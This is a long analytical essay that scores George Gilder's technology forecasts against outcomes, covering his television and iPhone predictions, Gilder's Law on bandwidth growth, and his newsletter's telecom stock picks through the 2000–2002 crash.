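# George Gilder's forecasting record and how much weight it gives his AI predictions

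## Who is George Gilder, and how does he make forecasts?

George Gilder (born 1939) is an American writer and investor who co-founded the Discovery Institute, a think tank in Seattle, and has forecast technology for about four decades. He first became famous for an economics book, *Wealth and Poverty* (1981), which argued the supply-side view that low taxes and free enterprise drive growth. It sold more than a million copies, and the money let him change subject. According to Rivlin's *Wired* profile, *The Madness of King George* (2002), he spent much of the next five years at Caltech studying chips under the physicist Carver Mead, who advised him to "listen to the technology." He also hired a calculus tutor and read, by his own count, hundreds of books, most of them textbooks.

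Those years led to *Microcosm* (1989), a book about the microchip. In *Life After Television* (1990), Gilder forecast that networked computers would replace broadcasting, and in *Telecosm* (2000), that fiber optics would make communication almost free. He also built an investment newsletter on that last forecast, which made him rich and then left him broke in the telecom crash. *Life After Google* (2018) is about blockchain, and *Gaming AI* (2020) is about artificial intelligence. He believes that AI cannot think and that it will create work rather than destroy it. If he is right, fears of mass unemployment and of machines that outthink people are misplaced.

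### From Moore's law to a date

Most of his technology forecasts start from either bandwidth or Moore's law. Bandwidth is the number of bits a communications link or network can carry per second. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gilder uses 18 months, which multiplies the count by about 100 over ten years, compared with 32 if it doubles every two years.

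In *Fiber Keeps Its Promise*, an essay for the magazine *Forbes ASAP*, Gilder (1997) called his forecasting technique "Moore's law matching". He estimates how much computing power a product needs, in mips (millions of instructions per second), and guesses the price at which ordinary people will buy it. He then uses Moore's law to project when the cost of the required mips will fall to that price, and that date is his forecast. Gilder wrote that he owed his reputation as a futurist solely to sticking with this technique for nearly 20 years.

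As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in 1997 a pocket video player needs 1,000 mips, a chip that powerful costs $1,600, and the player will sell in the millions once the chip costs $50. The price has to halve five times. If every doubling of transistors halves the cost of a given amount of computing, and each doubling takes 18 months, this takes seven and a half years and the player arrives in 2004. If each doubling takes two years, it arrives in 2007. A wrong guess about the hardware changes the date fairly little. If the player really needs 2,000 mips, the price has to halve once more, which adds 18 months at the faster pace.

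Gilder's published numbers often fit this pattern. In an extract from the 1994 edition of *Life After Television*, held in Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet, he expected a chip with about a billion transistors "early in the next decade". The leading devices at the time had about 20 million. Growing by a factor of 50 takes 5.6 doublings, or eight and a half years at 18 months each, which gives 2002.

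Gilder did not always follow the trend so closely. In a 1992 talk to the Society of Actuaries, he predicted that the microchip's power and cost-effectiveness would increase about a millionfold over the next ten years. Moore's law implies a hundredfold gain over that period. Gilder's own "law of the microcosm", under which cost-effectiveness rises with the square of the number of transistors on a chip, implies only a ten-thousandfold gain.

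### What the curve leaves out

Even when Gilder's arithmetic is sound, it gives only the earliest date at which a factory could make a product at a popular price. It doesn't show whether people will want the product, a question Gilder openly set aside. In the 1997 essay, he wrote "But I will pay no attention" after listing objections to his forecast that television would die, including the sets in 98 percent of American homes and the lasting appeal of couch-potato entertainment.

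He treated market evidence in much the same way. In Educom Review's *Talking with George Gilder* (1994), the interviewer asked why customers had shown so little loyalty to two trials of interactive television, one by GTE in Cerritos and one by US West and the cable company TCI in Denver. Gilder blamed the television set, which he called "inherently a couch potato device". He may have been partly right, but his answer also meant that no market test could count against the forecast until somebody built the right machine.

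Regulation is a less clear case. Gary Arlen, a telecom analyst whom Rivlin interviewed, thought Gilder was either naive about regulation or unwilling to factor it in. But Reason's *Magazines* (1994) summarizes a 1993 article in which Gilder argued at length about federal rules on "dark fiber", the installed but unused optical cable that telephone companies did not want to lease to rivals. He knew that regulators could hold a technology back, but he didn't add years to his forecasts to account for it.

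Gilder's failure to account for competition cost investors more than anything else he left out. Eric Schmidt, then chief executive of Google, told Rivlin that Gilder was right about abundance in bandwidth but wrong to assume that a surplus is good for investors, because in practice it leads to overbuilding and price wars. Schmidt's rule of thumb for Gilder's dates was to listen closely, then add five years.

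### Scoring a forecast

To score a forecast, we need a claim clear enough to be proven wrong, a date, and an outcome. We also need to count the misses, because anyone who publishes predictions for forty years will have some striking hits, and a list of hits alone can't show whether they came from skill or from making many predictions. Claims made after the fact about what could have been predicted don't count. For example, Gilder wrote in 1997 that a person who knew Moore's law in 1975 could have foreseen the PC, the CD and the cellular phone, but all three were already on sale when he wrote this.

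Each of Gilder's forecasts can be judged separately on whether the technology went where he said it would, whether it arrived when he said it would, and whether the companies he named won. Techdirt's *The Rise And Fall Of George Gilder* (2002) made the same distinctions after the telecom crash. It said many of his ideas about technology might be correct, if slower to arrive than he predicted, but picking the companies to carry them out was "a completely different ballgame".

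### Life After Television, thirty years on

The book exists in several versions, and the differences matter for checking what he foresaw and when. A short edition came out in 1990, and W. W. Norton reissued it. In June 1994 Norton published an expanded edition with five new chapters, which contains most of the lines that admirers now quote.

The book centers on the telecomputer, which Gilder also called the "teleputer". Publishers Weekly's *Life After Television*, a review of the first Norton edition, describes it as a personal computer adapted for video and linked by optical fiber to others around the world. Viewers would be able to get material from any station or newspaper and send out their own video. In a passage from the 1994 edition that Elon University preserves, Gilder wrote that telephone and television revenues were at a peak, but that the industries built around the two machines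 "will not survive the century".

Gilder's forecast about television failed, but how badly depends on what "television" means. He was right about the direction of scheduled broadcasting. Nielsen, which measures American audiences, found that in May 2025 streaming took 44.8 percent of television viewing, more than broadcast (20.1 percent) and cable (24.1 percent) combined for the first time. He was wrong about the set in the living room, because Nielsen's figures are for viewing on television sets. Elon University records that Gilder insisted in May 1994 that interactivity was "a computer function, not a television function". A defender could reply that a modern television is a computer with a large screen. That supports his idea but not his business advice. He told Educom Review that companies designing set-top boxes were making a mistake, and that firms that focused on the TV set would lose.

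He also expected a larger change, in who holds power over the media. In a 1994 *National Review* article, which Elon University excerpts, he foresaw networks of equals with "no center at all". Anyone can now publish video, as he predicted, but most of it reaches viewers through a few very large companies. Fourmilab's *Life after Google*, an admiring review of his 2018 book, attributes that concentration partly to the cheap bandwidth and computing on which he had based his forecasts, since both cost far less per unit in a giant data center than in a home.

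Five of the forecasts he made in 1993 and 1994 have dates and outcomes clear enough to compare:

| Forecast | Source | Due | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with a billion transistors | Reason; Elon University | 2000, or early 2000s | Intel's first processor above a billion shipped in 2006 | 3 to 6 years |
| PCs in more than 60 percent of homes | Elon University | 1998 or 1999 | US homes passed 60 percent in about 2003 | 4 to 5 years |
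| A cellular phone as the most common personal computer | Fourmilab | "The next decade" | Smartphones outsold PCs over a full year in 2011 | 2 to 7 years |
| Telecommuting, teleconferencing and telemedicine as part of the basic fabric of life | Elon University | 1999 | Mass adoption in the 2020 pandemic | About 20 years |
| The PC displaces the television set | Educom Review | 2004 | Streaming passed broadcast and cable in 2025, on television sets | About 20 years, and only in part |

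All five forecasts were roughly right about the direction of change, but all five came true later than Gilder predicted. Adding Schmidt's five years roughly corrects the forecasts that depended on what engineers could build and people could afford, but Gilder was two decades early on those that required employers, doctors or families to change their habits. Five cases are few, and other people might date the outcomes differently, but one would expect this pattern from a method that reads dates off a cost curve and ignores demand.

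The 1994 edition's predictions about companies had mixed results. Elon University quotes Gilder as writing that the real source of wealth was not at Nintendo, Sega, Sony or QVC but in the thousands of firms making PCs and software, and that companies catering to the television and consumer-electronics industries would end in "luxury backwaters". Software did produce enormous fortunes. Sega stopped making consoles in 2001, and 3DO, a game-machine company he had singled out as doomed, went bankrupt in 2003. But Nintendo and Sony went on to sell hundreds of millions of consoles.

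### The iPhone and Netflix

Conference organizers now use this book to promote Gilder. MoneyShow's speaker page, *George Gilder*, credits him with predicting the iPhone 13 years before its release and the rise of Netflix "more than a decade before it existed". FreedomFest's 2025 program also credits him with predicting the collapse of cable TV.

The iPhone claim is mostly fair. Apple released the phone in 2007, 13 years after the expanded edition came out in 1994. Fourmilab quotes a passage from that edition in which Gilder expected the most common personal computer to be "a digital cellular phone with an IP address", connected to thousands of databases. In speeches from that period, he added that it would recognize speech, navigate streets and collect its owner's mail and news. This is a good description of a smartphone, made when mobile phones did little except make calls. It doesn't mention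 a touchscreen, an app store or Apple, so he foresaw the kind of device but not the specific product or the company that profited from it.

The claim about Netflix is weaker. The company was founded in 1997 and began renting DVDs by post the following year, so even the 1990 edition came only seven years before its founding. The dates fit if "Netflix" means the streaming service, which began in 2007. Gilder wrote in the 1994 edition, according to an extract at Elon University, that filmmakers would stop making lowest-common-denominator appeals and reach individuals with special interests "anywhere, anytime". He foresaw video on demand, but he also expected computer networks to remove the middlemen between producer and audience, and Netflix is a large middleman. YouTube, with its millions of small producers, is closer to what he had in mind.

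Gilder told Educom Review that he saw no future for any of the cable channels. In the same interview, he expected the cable companies to do well by connecting computers, and they did build a large business selling internet access. Cable channels have lost much of their audience, but the decline has been slow, and they still account for a quarter of American viewing.

### The forecasts nobody advertises

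The speakers' pages leave out Gilder's failed forecasts. In 1990, according to Fourmilab, he expected that in a world of networked computers nobody would have to see unwanted advertisements. Advertising went on to finance most of the consumer internet. In a passage quoted in a 1995 review by FEE, a free-market foundation, he also said newspapers would prevail in the information age because they were better than anyone at gathering and presenting real information. American newspapers have since lost most of their print readers and advertising revenue. He got the direction wrong, again for an economic reason. Networks did cut the cost of printing and delivery, as he said, but they also drew away the advertisers.

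Gilder's worst failed forecast with a deadline was about schools. In 1996, according to Rivlin, he forecast that within five years online learning would give the most deprived child in the worst housing project better educational opportunities than suburban private-school pupils then had. In 2001 only about half of American homes had any internet connection, and the share was far lower among poor homes. Rivlin called the claim preposterous. That seems fair because, although fast connections were coming, a connection is only a small part of an education.

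Gilder was right that letters would decline, but wrong about how fast and about the death of the US Postal Service. Reason reports that in 1993 he compared the 13-cent cost of faxing a page across the country with the 29-cent cost of a letter, and argued that falling fax prices would stop the service from raising its own and make it an anachronism. According to Rivlin, he later claimed that the Web would quickly finish it off. The Christian Science Monitor's *In an electronic age, the letter endures*, published in 2004, judged that hand-delivered paper would almost certainly survive. First-class mail kept growing until 2001 and has since fallen by more than half, because of email and online billing rather than the fax. Meanwhile, online shopping has given the service parcels to carry.

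In *The Silicon Eye* (2005), Gilder backed a single company, Foveon, co-founded by Carver Mead, the physicist who had taught him to "listen to the technology." Foveon made an image sensor that recorded red, green and blue at every point of the picture. An ordinary sensor records one color per point, and a processor fills in the others. According to the book's subtitle, Foveon aimed to make all current computers, cameras and cell phones obsolete. An aim is weaker than a forecast, and publishers like bold subtitles, but the sensor was used in only a handful of cameras, nearly all made by the Japanese company Sigma, which bought Foveon in 2008. Phones did replace most compact cameras within a decade, but they used conventional sensors.

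## Was Gilder's Law right about bandwidth?

Gilder's forecasts about television, schools and the post all assumed that networks would soon be fast and nearly free. He quantified that assumption in Gilder's Law, which he first called the law of the telecosm. "Telecosm" was his word for the merging of computers with fiber-optic and wireless communications. The law's core claim is that total bandwidth grows far faster than computing power, but he changed his figure for the growth several times in six years.

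Gilder (1994), in *The Bandwidth Tidal Wave*, expected bandwidth to expand "from five to 100 times as fast" as microprocessor speeds. That range is too wide to score. If microprocessor speeds double every 18 months, bandwidth doubles about every three and a half months at the bottom of the range and about every five and a half days at the top. The testable version came in 1997, when Gilder wrote that the total bandwidth of communications systems would triple every year for 25 years. According to Rivlin, Gilder announced in 1998 that the world's supply of bandwidth would double every four months, and by mid-2000 he had slowed this to every six months and named the law after himself.

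In a popular wording of the law, usually credited to *Telecosm*, bandwidth grows three times as fast as computer power. This matches the 2000 version, since six months is a third of 18. Gilder used a similar phrase in the 1994 essay, but to describe the price and performance of signal-processing chips, not networks.

| Version | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
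| Moore's law at 18 months | 1.6-fold | 18 months | 10-fold |
| Gilder, 1997 | 3-fold (up 200 percent) | 7.6 months | 243-fold |
| Gilder, 1998 | 8-fold | 4 months | 33,000-fold |
| Gilder, 2000 | 4-fold | 6 months | 1,000-fold |

After five years, the 1998 version gives about 135 times as much bandwidth as the one he published a year earlier.

### Many colors down one fiber

Light fades as it travels through glass. Phone companies used to restore it about every 35 kilometers by converting it into an electronic signal, boosting the signal, and converting it back. A fiber could therefore carry no more than the electronics could handle, between 2.5 and 10 billion bits per second. In the late 1980s, David Payne's team at the University of Southampton pioneered an amplifier that avoids this conversion, and Bell Labs and others developed it further. The amplifier is a short stretch of fiber with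 erbium, a rare earth, added to it. When a cheap laser energizes the erbium, the fiber amplifies passing light directly.

Winzer, an engineer at Bell Labs, explains in a review of the field that erbium amplifiers made wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM) practical because they boost many colors of light at once. WDM sends many colors down one fiber. Each color comes from its own laser and carries its own data, and filters separate the colors at the far end. A phone company could now multiply the capacity of its buried cables by changing the equipment attached to them.

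Gilder championed both technologies early, against expert advice. He says that Bellcore, the regional phone companies' research laboratory, summoned him in about 1992 to explain why he was wrong. Charles Brackett's team told him that tuning to one of scores of colors of light was no simpler than picking a time slot out of a single fast stream, and that electronic switching was improving faster than optical switching. Four years later, three laboratories announced that they had sent a trillion bits per second down one fiber, and Sprint was installing a WDM system made by Ciena.

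Gilder was right about transmission, but Brackett's team had a point about switching. Gilder imagined a "fibersphere" in which people would tune in to a color of light as they tune a radio. He told Kelly in *When Bandwidth Is Free* (1993) that the phone companies' huge switching apparatus would be almost worthless within ten years. Instead, the internet came to rely on routers, which are electronic switches that direct each packet of data.

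Gilder's estimate of what a single fiber could carry has held up best. In the early 1990s he put it at 25 terabits (trillion bits) per second, ten thousand times what most experts then assumed. Winzer reports commercial systems carrying up to 70 terabits per second by 2016. *World Record* (2026), from Japan's national communications laboratory, NICT, reports 450 terabits per second over fiber already in the ground in London. Gilder gave no date for his figure, so we can score only its direction and size, and on both he was, if anything, too cautious.

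He was also right for a time about mobile phones. He backed code-division multiple access (CDMA), in which all the phones in an area transmit over the same frequencies at once. Each phone combines its signal with its own code, which the base station uses to separate its call from the others. Hilary Mine, an analyst at Probe Research, told Rivlin that Gilder had won the argument over CDMA, and by 2002 a third of US cell phones used it. Third-generation mobile networks around the world adopted CDMA, but it was replaced in the fourth generation.

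### Equipment, installed capacity and traffic

"Total bandwidth" could mean the capacity of the best equipment, the capacity companies have installed, or the capacity people use. These grew at very different rates in the late 1990s, and Gilder's Law looks much more accurate for the best equipment than for use.

In 2002 Gilder defended the law by comparing a 1995 system with one that the manufacturer Corvis was then selling. He told Rivlin that the gain was 11,000-fold in just over six years, or a doubling about every six months. The improvements he cited don't multiply to that number. The number of colors of light rose from 4 to 280, and the speed of each color rose from 620 million bits per second to 10 billion, a combined gain of about 1,100-fold per fiber. Cables also held six times as many fibers, which raises the total to about 6,800. Including the longer distance a signal could travel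 before it needed regenerating (2,000 miles, up from 300) raises it to about 45,000.

The gain per fiber is the fairest of these measures, because extra fibers are just more glass and longer distances save money without adding bandwidth. That gain was slightly more than a tripling every year, which fits the 1997 version of his law better than the version he was defending. But Gilder compared a modest system from 1995 with the most advanced one on sale. Winzer estimates that the capacity of commercial systems doubled each year for about five years during the boom.

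Evidence on installed capacity is mixed. In *What Next?* (1999), the text of his Turing Award lecture, the computer scientist Jim Gray called Gilder's tripling forecast "pessimistic" because deployed bandwidth seemed to be growing even faster. He gave no figures, but data on undersea cables support him. The combined capacity of cables from the United States across the Atlantic and Pacific rose from 36 billion bits per second in 1997 to 868 billion in 2000, close to tripling every year.

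Those cable figures come from the economist Galbi (2000), who drew the opposite conclusion about bandwidth overall. His paper, *Growth in the "New Economy"*, quoted Gilder's forecast and tested it against data at the Federal Communications Commission, where he worked. The bandwidth that the regional Bell companies sold between their offices grew 33 percent a year from 1995 to 1999, the same rate as in the first half of the decade. Even if new local competitors had grown from nothing to the size of the Bells in those four years, the combined growth would have been only 58 percent a year. These figures are a good test of Gilder's Law as a claim about *total* bandwidth, and it failed. They are weak evidence of what optical technology could do, because the Bells' networks mostly carried older services and the internet was still a small part of the total.

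Traffic also fell short. Odlyzko, then at AT&T Labs, found in *Internet growth* that traffic on the main US internet links had roughly doubled each year since early 1997. It had doubled every three or four months only briefly, in 1995 and 1996, yet executives and officials kept repeating that rate for years. Gilder's 1998 law gave the same rate for the supply of bandwidth. Odlyzko showed that sustained traffic growth at that rate was implausible. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17 million-fold. That would be about 1.5 million bits per second, around the clock, for each of 500 million users, most of whom had modems that could carry at most 28,000.

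Odlyzko also had good data on a link between the United States and the Swiss academic network. From 1996 to 2001, the link's capacity grew 165 percent a year, while traffic into Switzerland grew 88 percent. When the network tripled the link's capacity at the end of 1998, traffic rose only briefly above its usual trend. Supply could grow faster than demand for years, and in the crash that gap helped ruin many of the companies Gilder had recommended.

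### Twenty-five years of tripling

In 1997, Gilder forecast that bandwidth would triple every year for 25 years, which would have multiplied it by about 850 billion by 2022. In the same essay, he estimated the average traffic on all the world's communications networks in 1996 at one terabit per second. Capacity is always higher than average traffic, so this is a low starting point, but tripling from there would still have given every person alive in 2022 about 100 terabits per second, more than a whole commercial fiber carried in 2016.

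Actual growth was far smaller on every measure, though each one covers something different. The research firm TeleGeography counts the capacity of internet links that cross national borders. That capacity was 77 terabits per second (Tbps) in 2012, according to the trade publication Cablefax, and *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* (Brodsky, 2026) gives the latest total. These figures exclude domestic links and the private networks of companies such as Google. *International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps* (Mauldin, 2025) reports a broader TeleGeography series that includes the private networks but counts only the international bandwidth in use.

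The equipment maker Cisco estimated worldwide internet traffic at 1.2 zettabytes in 2016, or about 300 terabits per second on average, according to a VoxEU article by the economist Richard Baldwin. Gilder's figure for 1996 covered all networks, not just the internet, so comparing the two slightly understates growth. Entropy Economics, a research firm run by a former editor of Gilder's newsletter, estimated the bandwidth available to the average American consumer. *The coming capacity crunch* (2009), a conference paper by Andrew Chraplyvy of Bell Labs, gives the long-run growth in how much one fiber can carry.

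| Measure | Period | Actual growth | Growth per year | If it had tripled yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International internet capacity (Cablefax, Brodsky) | 2012–2026 | 29-fold | 27 percent | 4.8 million-fold |
| International bandwidth in use, with private networks (Mauldin) | 2020–2024 | 3-fold | 32 percent | 81-fold |
| World traffic (Gilder, VoxEU) | 1996–2016 | 300-fold | 33 percent | 3.5 billion-fold |
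| US consumer bandwidth per person (Entropy Economics) | 2000–2008 | 85-fold | 74 percent | 6,600-fold |
| Capacity per fiber (*The coming capacity crunch*) | Typical decade, about 1989–2009 | 100-fold | 58 percent | 59,000-fold |

Moore's law, with the 18-month doubling time Gilder used, implies growth of 59 percent a year. Only consumer bandwidth clearly grew faster than that, and it did so while Americans were replacing dial-up modems with broadband. The capacity of a fiber grew at about the same rate as Moore's law. So even the weaker claim, that bandwidth grows faster than computing power, held for only some measures and periods.

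Growth has also slowed. International internet capacity grew 68 percent in 2008, 40 percent in 2012 and 23 percent in 2026. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) reports that traffic through internet exchanges, where networks hand data to one another, grew 23 percent in 2023 and 17 percent in 2024. AI has not yet reversed the slowdown. Operators of public internet backbones told TeleGeography that AI had not caused a surge in their traffic, Brodsky reports.

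Schmidt's habit of adding five years to Gilder's dates doesn't correct an overestimated growth rate, because the gap between forecast and actual bandwidth widens every year. At Gilder's pace, the growth in international capacity from 2012 to 2026 would have taken just over three years instead of 14. Five more years also wouldn't have been enough for the one dated total Gilder gave Rivlin, that optical networks would deliver 8 petabits (8,000 terabits) per second by 2004. International bandwidth in use was 6.4 petabits per second in 2024 and, at its recent growth rate, would have passed 8 in 2025. Including domestic networks would make that date earlier, but Cisco's estimate for all internet traffic in 2016 was only about a twenty-fifth of Gilder's figure.

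### Why the growth slowed

Gilder based his law partly on the work of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Shannon's formula also explains why tripling could not last. The most data a channel can carry is

capacity = width of the frequency band × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power).

WDM widened the band in use, and capacity rises in direct proportion to width. *Scaling Optical Fiber Networks* (Optics & Photonics News, 2015) reports that a modern system carried about 100 colors of light and that the range a standard erbium amplifier covers was filling up. Engineers then had to pack more bits into each unit of frequency, but that number grows only with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. To double it, they have to square the ratio, for example from about 300 to about 100,000. Winzer calls the necessary improvements in glass practically unrealistic. A stronger signal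 doesn't solve the problem either, because intense light distorts itself inside the fiber.

Optics & Photonics News estimates that using more of the spectrum could increase capacity only about fivefold. After that, companies need more paths for the light. In October, Zhou (2026) reported in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that engineers had sent 3.2 petabits per second through 10.3 kilometers of fiber with 24 separate cores. But running more systems side by side doesn't by itself lower the cost of each bit. Moore's law lasted because smaller transistors kept making computing cheaper. Gilder saw engineers filling an almost empty fiber, which they could do only once, and projected that pace for 25 years.

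### Was it right to waste bandwidth?

Gilder's defenders concede the growth rate but defend his claim about the effect of abundant bandwidth. Schmidt told Rivlin that bandwidth was doubling about every 12 months, but that Gilder was the first to see that it would matter as much as the microprocessor had. Schmidt was not a neutral judge, because Gilder had named him in the 1994 essay as one of the few people who understood the coming change, and had credited him with the idea that fast networks would "hollow out" the personal computer.

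Baldwin's defense at VoxEU is similar. He uses Gilder's Law to explain globalization, arguing that growth in our ability to transmit information drives a "virtual globalisation". He also credits Gilder with realizing that computing and storage would move from the PC to what we now call the cloud. But he concedes that transmission speeds doubled every six months for only a few years, and that Cisco and others now expect data rates to grow more slowly than processing power. His argument depends only on a large, sustained increase in traffic, which did happen. It would work almost as well with growth of 30 percent a year, so its success is little evidence for Gilder's number.

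The number matters more for engineers, because Gilder drew a design rule from it. He told Kelly that successful businesses "waste" whatever is becoming cheap, and that people who wasted bandwidth would beat those developing "exquisite new compression tools". A year later he wrote that, in the extreme case, video would cross the network uncompressed. Streaming services instead compress ultra-high-definition films, which would need more than two billion bits per second uncompressed, to around one percent of that rate.

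In *The Gilder Fallacy*, a 2005 post on Platformonomics, Charles Fitzgerald argued that the rule was wrong because customers never got the improvement seen in the laboratory. Phone companies' pricing, local taxes and the cost of the last stretch of line to each home kept the savings from reaching them. Galbi had likewise found that average US prices for bandwidth in use hardly fell in the late 1990s. Fitzgerald also quoted a paper by Gray, who had earlier called Gilder's forecast pessimistic. In the paper, Gray observed that telecom prices had fallen more slowly than those of any other information technology over 40 years, and he advised engineers to "put the computation near the data". He calculated that sending work elsewhere over the internet was worthwhile only if each gigabyte sent gave a processor about a day's work.

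Later practice mostly supports Gray. Content companies store copies of popular videos close to viewers because this costs less than sending each one across the world. Cablefax and Brodsky both list such storage among the reasons long-distance traffic has grown more slowly. But Gilder's advice was sound for people who ran networks. Odlyzko found that customers bought fast links and left them mostly idle to get quick responses, and that adding spare capacity was often cheaper than carefully managing a full link.

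Fitzgerald allowed one exception to his argument, that a company could get close to the laboratory's rate of improvement if it built its own network. The largest technology companies built their own networks. By 2024, according to Mauldin, content and cloud networks, chiefly those of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, accounted for almost three-quarters of international bandwidth in use. In 1993, by contrast, Gilder had told Kelly that building the fibersphere would take "scores of thousands of small companies".

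## How well did he pick winners, in telecom stocks and in blockchain?

In mid-1996 Gilder began using the Gilder Technology Report, an eight-page monthly newsletter that cost $295 a year, to tell investors which companies he expected to build the new networks and profit from them. Most of each issue was about lasers, chips and amplifiers, but people subscribed for the last page, which listed companies he considered "telecosmic". The first print run was 8,000. By the end of 2000, according to Rivlin, the newsletter had more than 70,000 paying subscribers and brought in $20 million a year.

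Forbes published and marketed Gilder's newsletter and split the proceeds with his company. From 1997, Rich Karlgaard, the publisher of *Forbes ASAP*, praised Gilder's stock picking in his columns. Rivlin found that Karlgaard gave readers a toll-free number for subscriptions without telling them that the magazine had a stake.

### The Gilder effect

When Gilder added a company to his list, its share price jumped. Wall Street called this the Gilder effect. Rothstein (2000), a subscriber, wrote in *The New Prophet of a Techno Faith Rich in Profits* that prices soared within minutes of an announcement and slipped back over the following days. Rivlin reports that some stocks rose more than 50 percent within an hour.

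These jumps show that Gilder had influence, which is different from foresight. They also make his returns hard to measure. Suppose a stock trades at $20, jumps to $30 when he names it, and settles at $25. The pick has gained 25 percent from its price before the announcement, but a subscriber who bought at $30 has lost 17 percent.

Economists don't seem to have studied the Gilder effect, but they have studied a similar newsletter. *Do Investment Newsletters Move Markets?* (Powers, 2013) examined 220 of its recommendations from 2001 to 2010. Over the two days from each announcement, the stocks rose an average of 2.12 percent more than expected given the market's movement. A summary by the CFA Institute (2013) adds that a portfolio of the newsletter's picks earned slightly less than the market, even before subtracting the $995 subscription. An earlier New York Fed report, *The performance of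 investment newsletters*, found that newsletters as a group did not beat suitable benchmarks and tended to recommend stocks that had recently done well.

### The good years

For a while Gilder did far better than that. Early in 2000 Karlgaard credited his picks with a 247 percent return over the previous ten months. Gilder told Rivlin that in 1999 he had six of the top nine stocks in the S&P and four of the top eight on the Nasdaq.

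His best pick was Qualcomm, the company behind CDMA, which he was recommending in 1996 when most analysts doubted its future. Futrelle (2002), in *What happened to tech's biggest fan?*, found that even after the crash Qualcomm's shares were up more than 800 percent from Gilder's first mention. Someone who put equal sums into nine companies would break even if one rose that much and the other eight went to zero.

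He also made bad picks in those years. In 1997 he suggested that readers short Microsoft, which means borrowing its shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. According to Rivlin, an investor who shorted $10,000 of the stock could have lost up to $25,000. In 1999 Gilder told *Forbes* readers who wanted to "make a killing over the next five years" to buy Globalstar, a satellite phone company, or Loral. Globalstar went bankrupt in February 2002, and by then Loral had fallen 88 percent.

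### Nine stars

In *Telecosm*, published in September 2000, Gilder highlighted nine companies as the "stars" of the new era. Futrelle recorded what had happened to their shares by April 2002:

| Company | Change in share price | What remained of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm | −34% | $660 |
| Texas Instruments | −49% | $510 |
| Broadcom | −85% | $150 |
| Lucent | −88% | $120 |
| Nortel | −95% | $50 |
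| JDS Uniphase | −95% | $50 |
| Level 3 | −96% | $40 |
| Avanex | −97% | $30 |
| Global Crossing | −99% | $10 |
| **All nine** | **−82%** | **$1,620 of $9,000** |

Nearly every technology stock fell in this period, so the fair comparison is with the Nasdaq Composite index. It closed at 4,206 at the end of August 2000, 3,673 at the end of September and 1,845 at the end of March 2002, a fall of 56 percent from August or 50 percent from September. The same $9,000 in the index would have shrunk to between $3,900 and $4,500. Only Qualcomm clearly beat the index, and Texas Instruments roughly matched it.

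The nine stars were only part of Gilder's list. An admiring subscriber tracked the rest in an index of every listed company that traded on a major American exchange. Daily Speculations' *The 76% Solution* (2006) gives its yearly returns, with estimates for 1997 and 1998. Compounding them shows how much depended on when a reader started:

| $1,000 invested at the start of | Value at | Gilder's list | Nasdaq | S&P 500 |
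|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | End of 1999 | $6,880 | $3,180 | $2,000 |
| 1997 | End of 2002 | $970 | $1,040 | $1,200 |
| 1997 | Early March 2006 | $2,870 | $1,800 | $1,760 |
| 2000 | End of 2002 | $140 | $330 | $600 |
| 2000 | Early March 2006 | $420 | $570 | $880 |

The list had returned an average of 12 percent a year since 1997, against 6.5 percent for the Nasdaq, and the subscriber argued that this suggested "significant added value". But the advantage came from 1999 alone, when the list rose 284 percent and the Nasdaq 86 percent. Without that year, the list would have lost a quarter of its value over the period and the Nasdaq 3 percent. The list also trailed the Nasdaq in five of the nine full years, including all three years of the crash. Unusually volatile technology stocks, chosen without any skill, could produce much the same record.

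Few subscribers had been reading the newsletter since 1997, when its circulation was around 10,000. Gilder told Rivlin that half his readers signed up at the "hysterical peak" of the market, so the last two rows of the table are closer to what a typical subscriber would have experienced.

The list fell 94.1 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, then recovered strongly. Om.co's *George Gilder, deconstructed* quotes an October 2003 *New York Times* article that put the list's gain over the previous 52 weeks at 221 percent, against 71 percent for the Nasdaq. That gain slightly more than tripled the list's value, but recovering the earlier loss required a 17-fold rise. In March 2006 the list was still 74 percent below its high, while the Nasdaq was 54 percent below. The list then lost 31 percent in eleven weeks, Sears (2006) reported that July in *Oh, Dear*.

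In a promotional letter, the Gilder Technology Report (2004) still claimed to have "comfortably doubled" the returns of the S&P 500 since its launch. The subscriber's index supports that claim for someone who bought at the start of 1997, but someone who bought three years later had done far worse than the S&P. The letter also boasted that Broadcom had risen from $13.41 to $246, without mentioning that it then collapsed. It called Foveon, a maker of camera sensors, as close to a "can't-lose" proposition as one could find in high technology.

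### Global Crossing

Gilder's favorite stock was Global Crossing. Gary Winnick founded the company in 1997 to lay fiber-optic cable under the oceans and between large cities, and to sell the capacity to big customers such as phone companies and internet providers. Gilder wrote that it would "change the world economy". He avoided owning stock in most of the companies he wrote about, because of the conflict of interest, but he did own shares in Global Crossing.

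Gilder kept supporting Global Crossing as its share price fell. In February 2001 he predicted that the company and its rival 360networks would fight for worldwide supremacy, but that "in a trillion-dollar market, there will be no loser" (*The Economist*, quoted in Quiggin, *Today's Economist quotes the conventional*). 360networks sought bankruptcy protection that June. In mid-2001 he told worried investors in Global Crossing that their "current qualms will seem insignificant".

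Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy on January 28, 2002, with $12.5 billion in debts. Its network linked more than 200 cities in 27 countries, according to Knowledge at Wharton, but the company never had enough customers to make a profit. Nine days after the filing, Gilder returned to his subscribers' online forum and recommended another stock, National Semiconductor.

The crash ruined Gilder too. In March 2000, when bankers were discussing a public offering that might value his company at $200 million, he agreed to pay $8.5 million to buy out his partners. His newsletters had a combined 110,000 subscribers in early 2000, but by 2003 only the original survived, with 8,500 (Hafner, 2003, *The Revolution Is Coming, Eventually*). The lost subscriptions also left him with a large tax bill, because money that readers had paid in advance became taxable income once their subscriptions ran out.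 A former partner held a legal claim on his house, and Gilder was due to pay him $10,000 a month for 17 years. His church, to which he had given shares in Global Crossing and Avanex, also lost heavily.

### The warning he didn't publish

Gilder told Rivlin, "I knew that it was going to crash, I really did." He said that in early 2000 he had advised people, but only on the Telecosm Lounge online forum, to sell half their shares. Rivlin read several years of the newsletter and found no hint of a warning.

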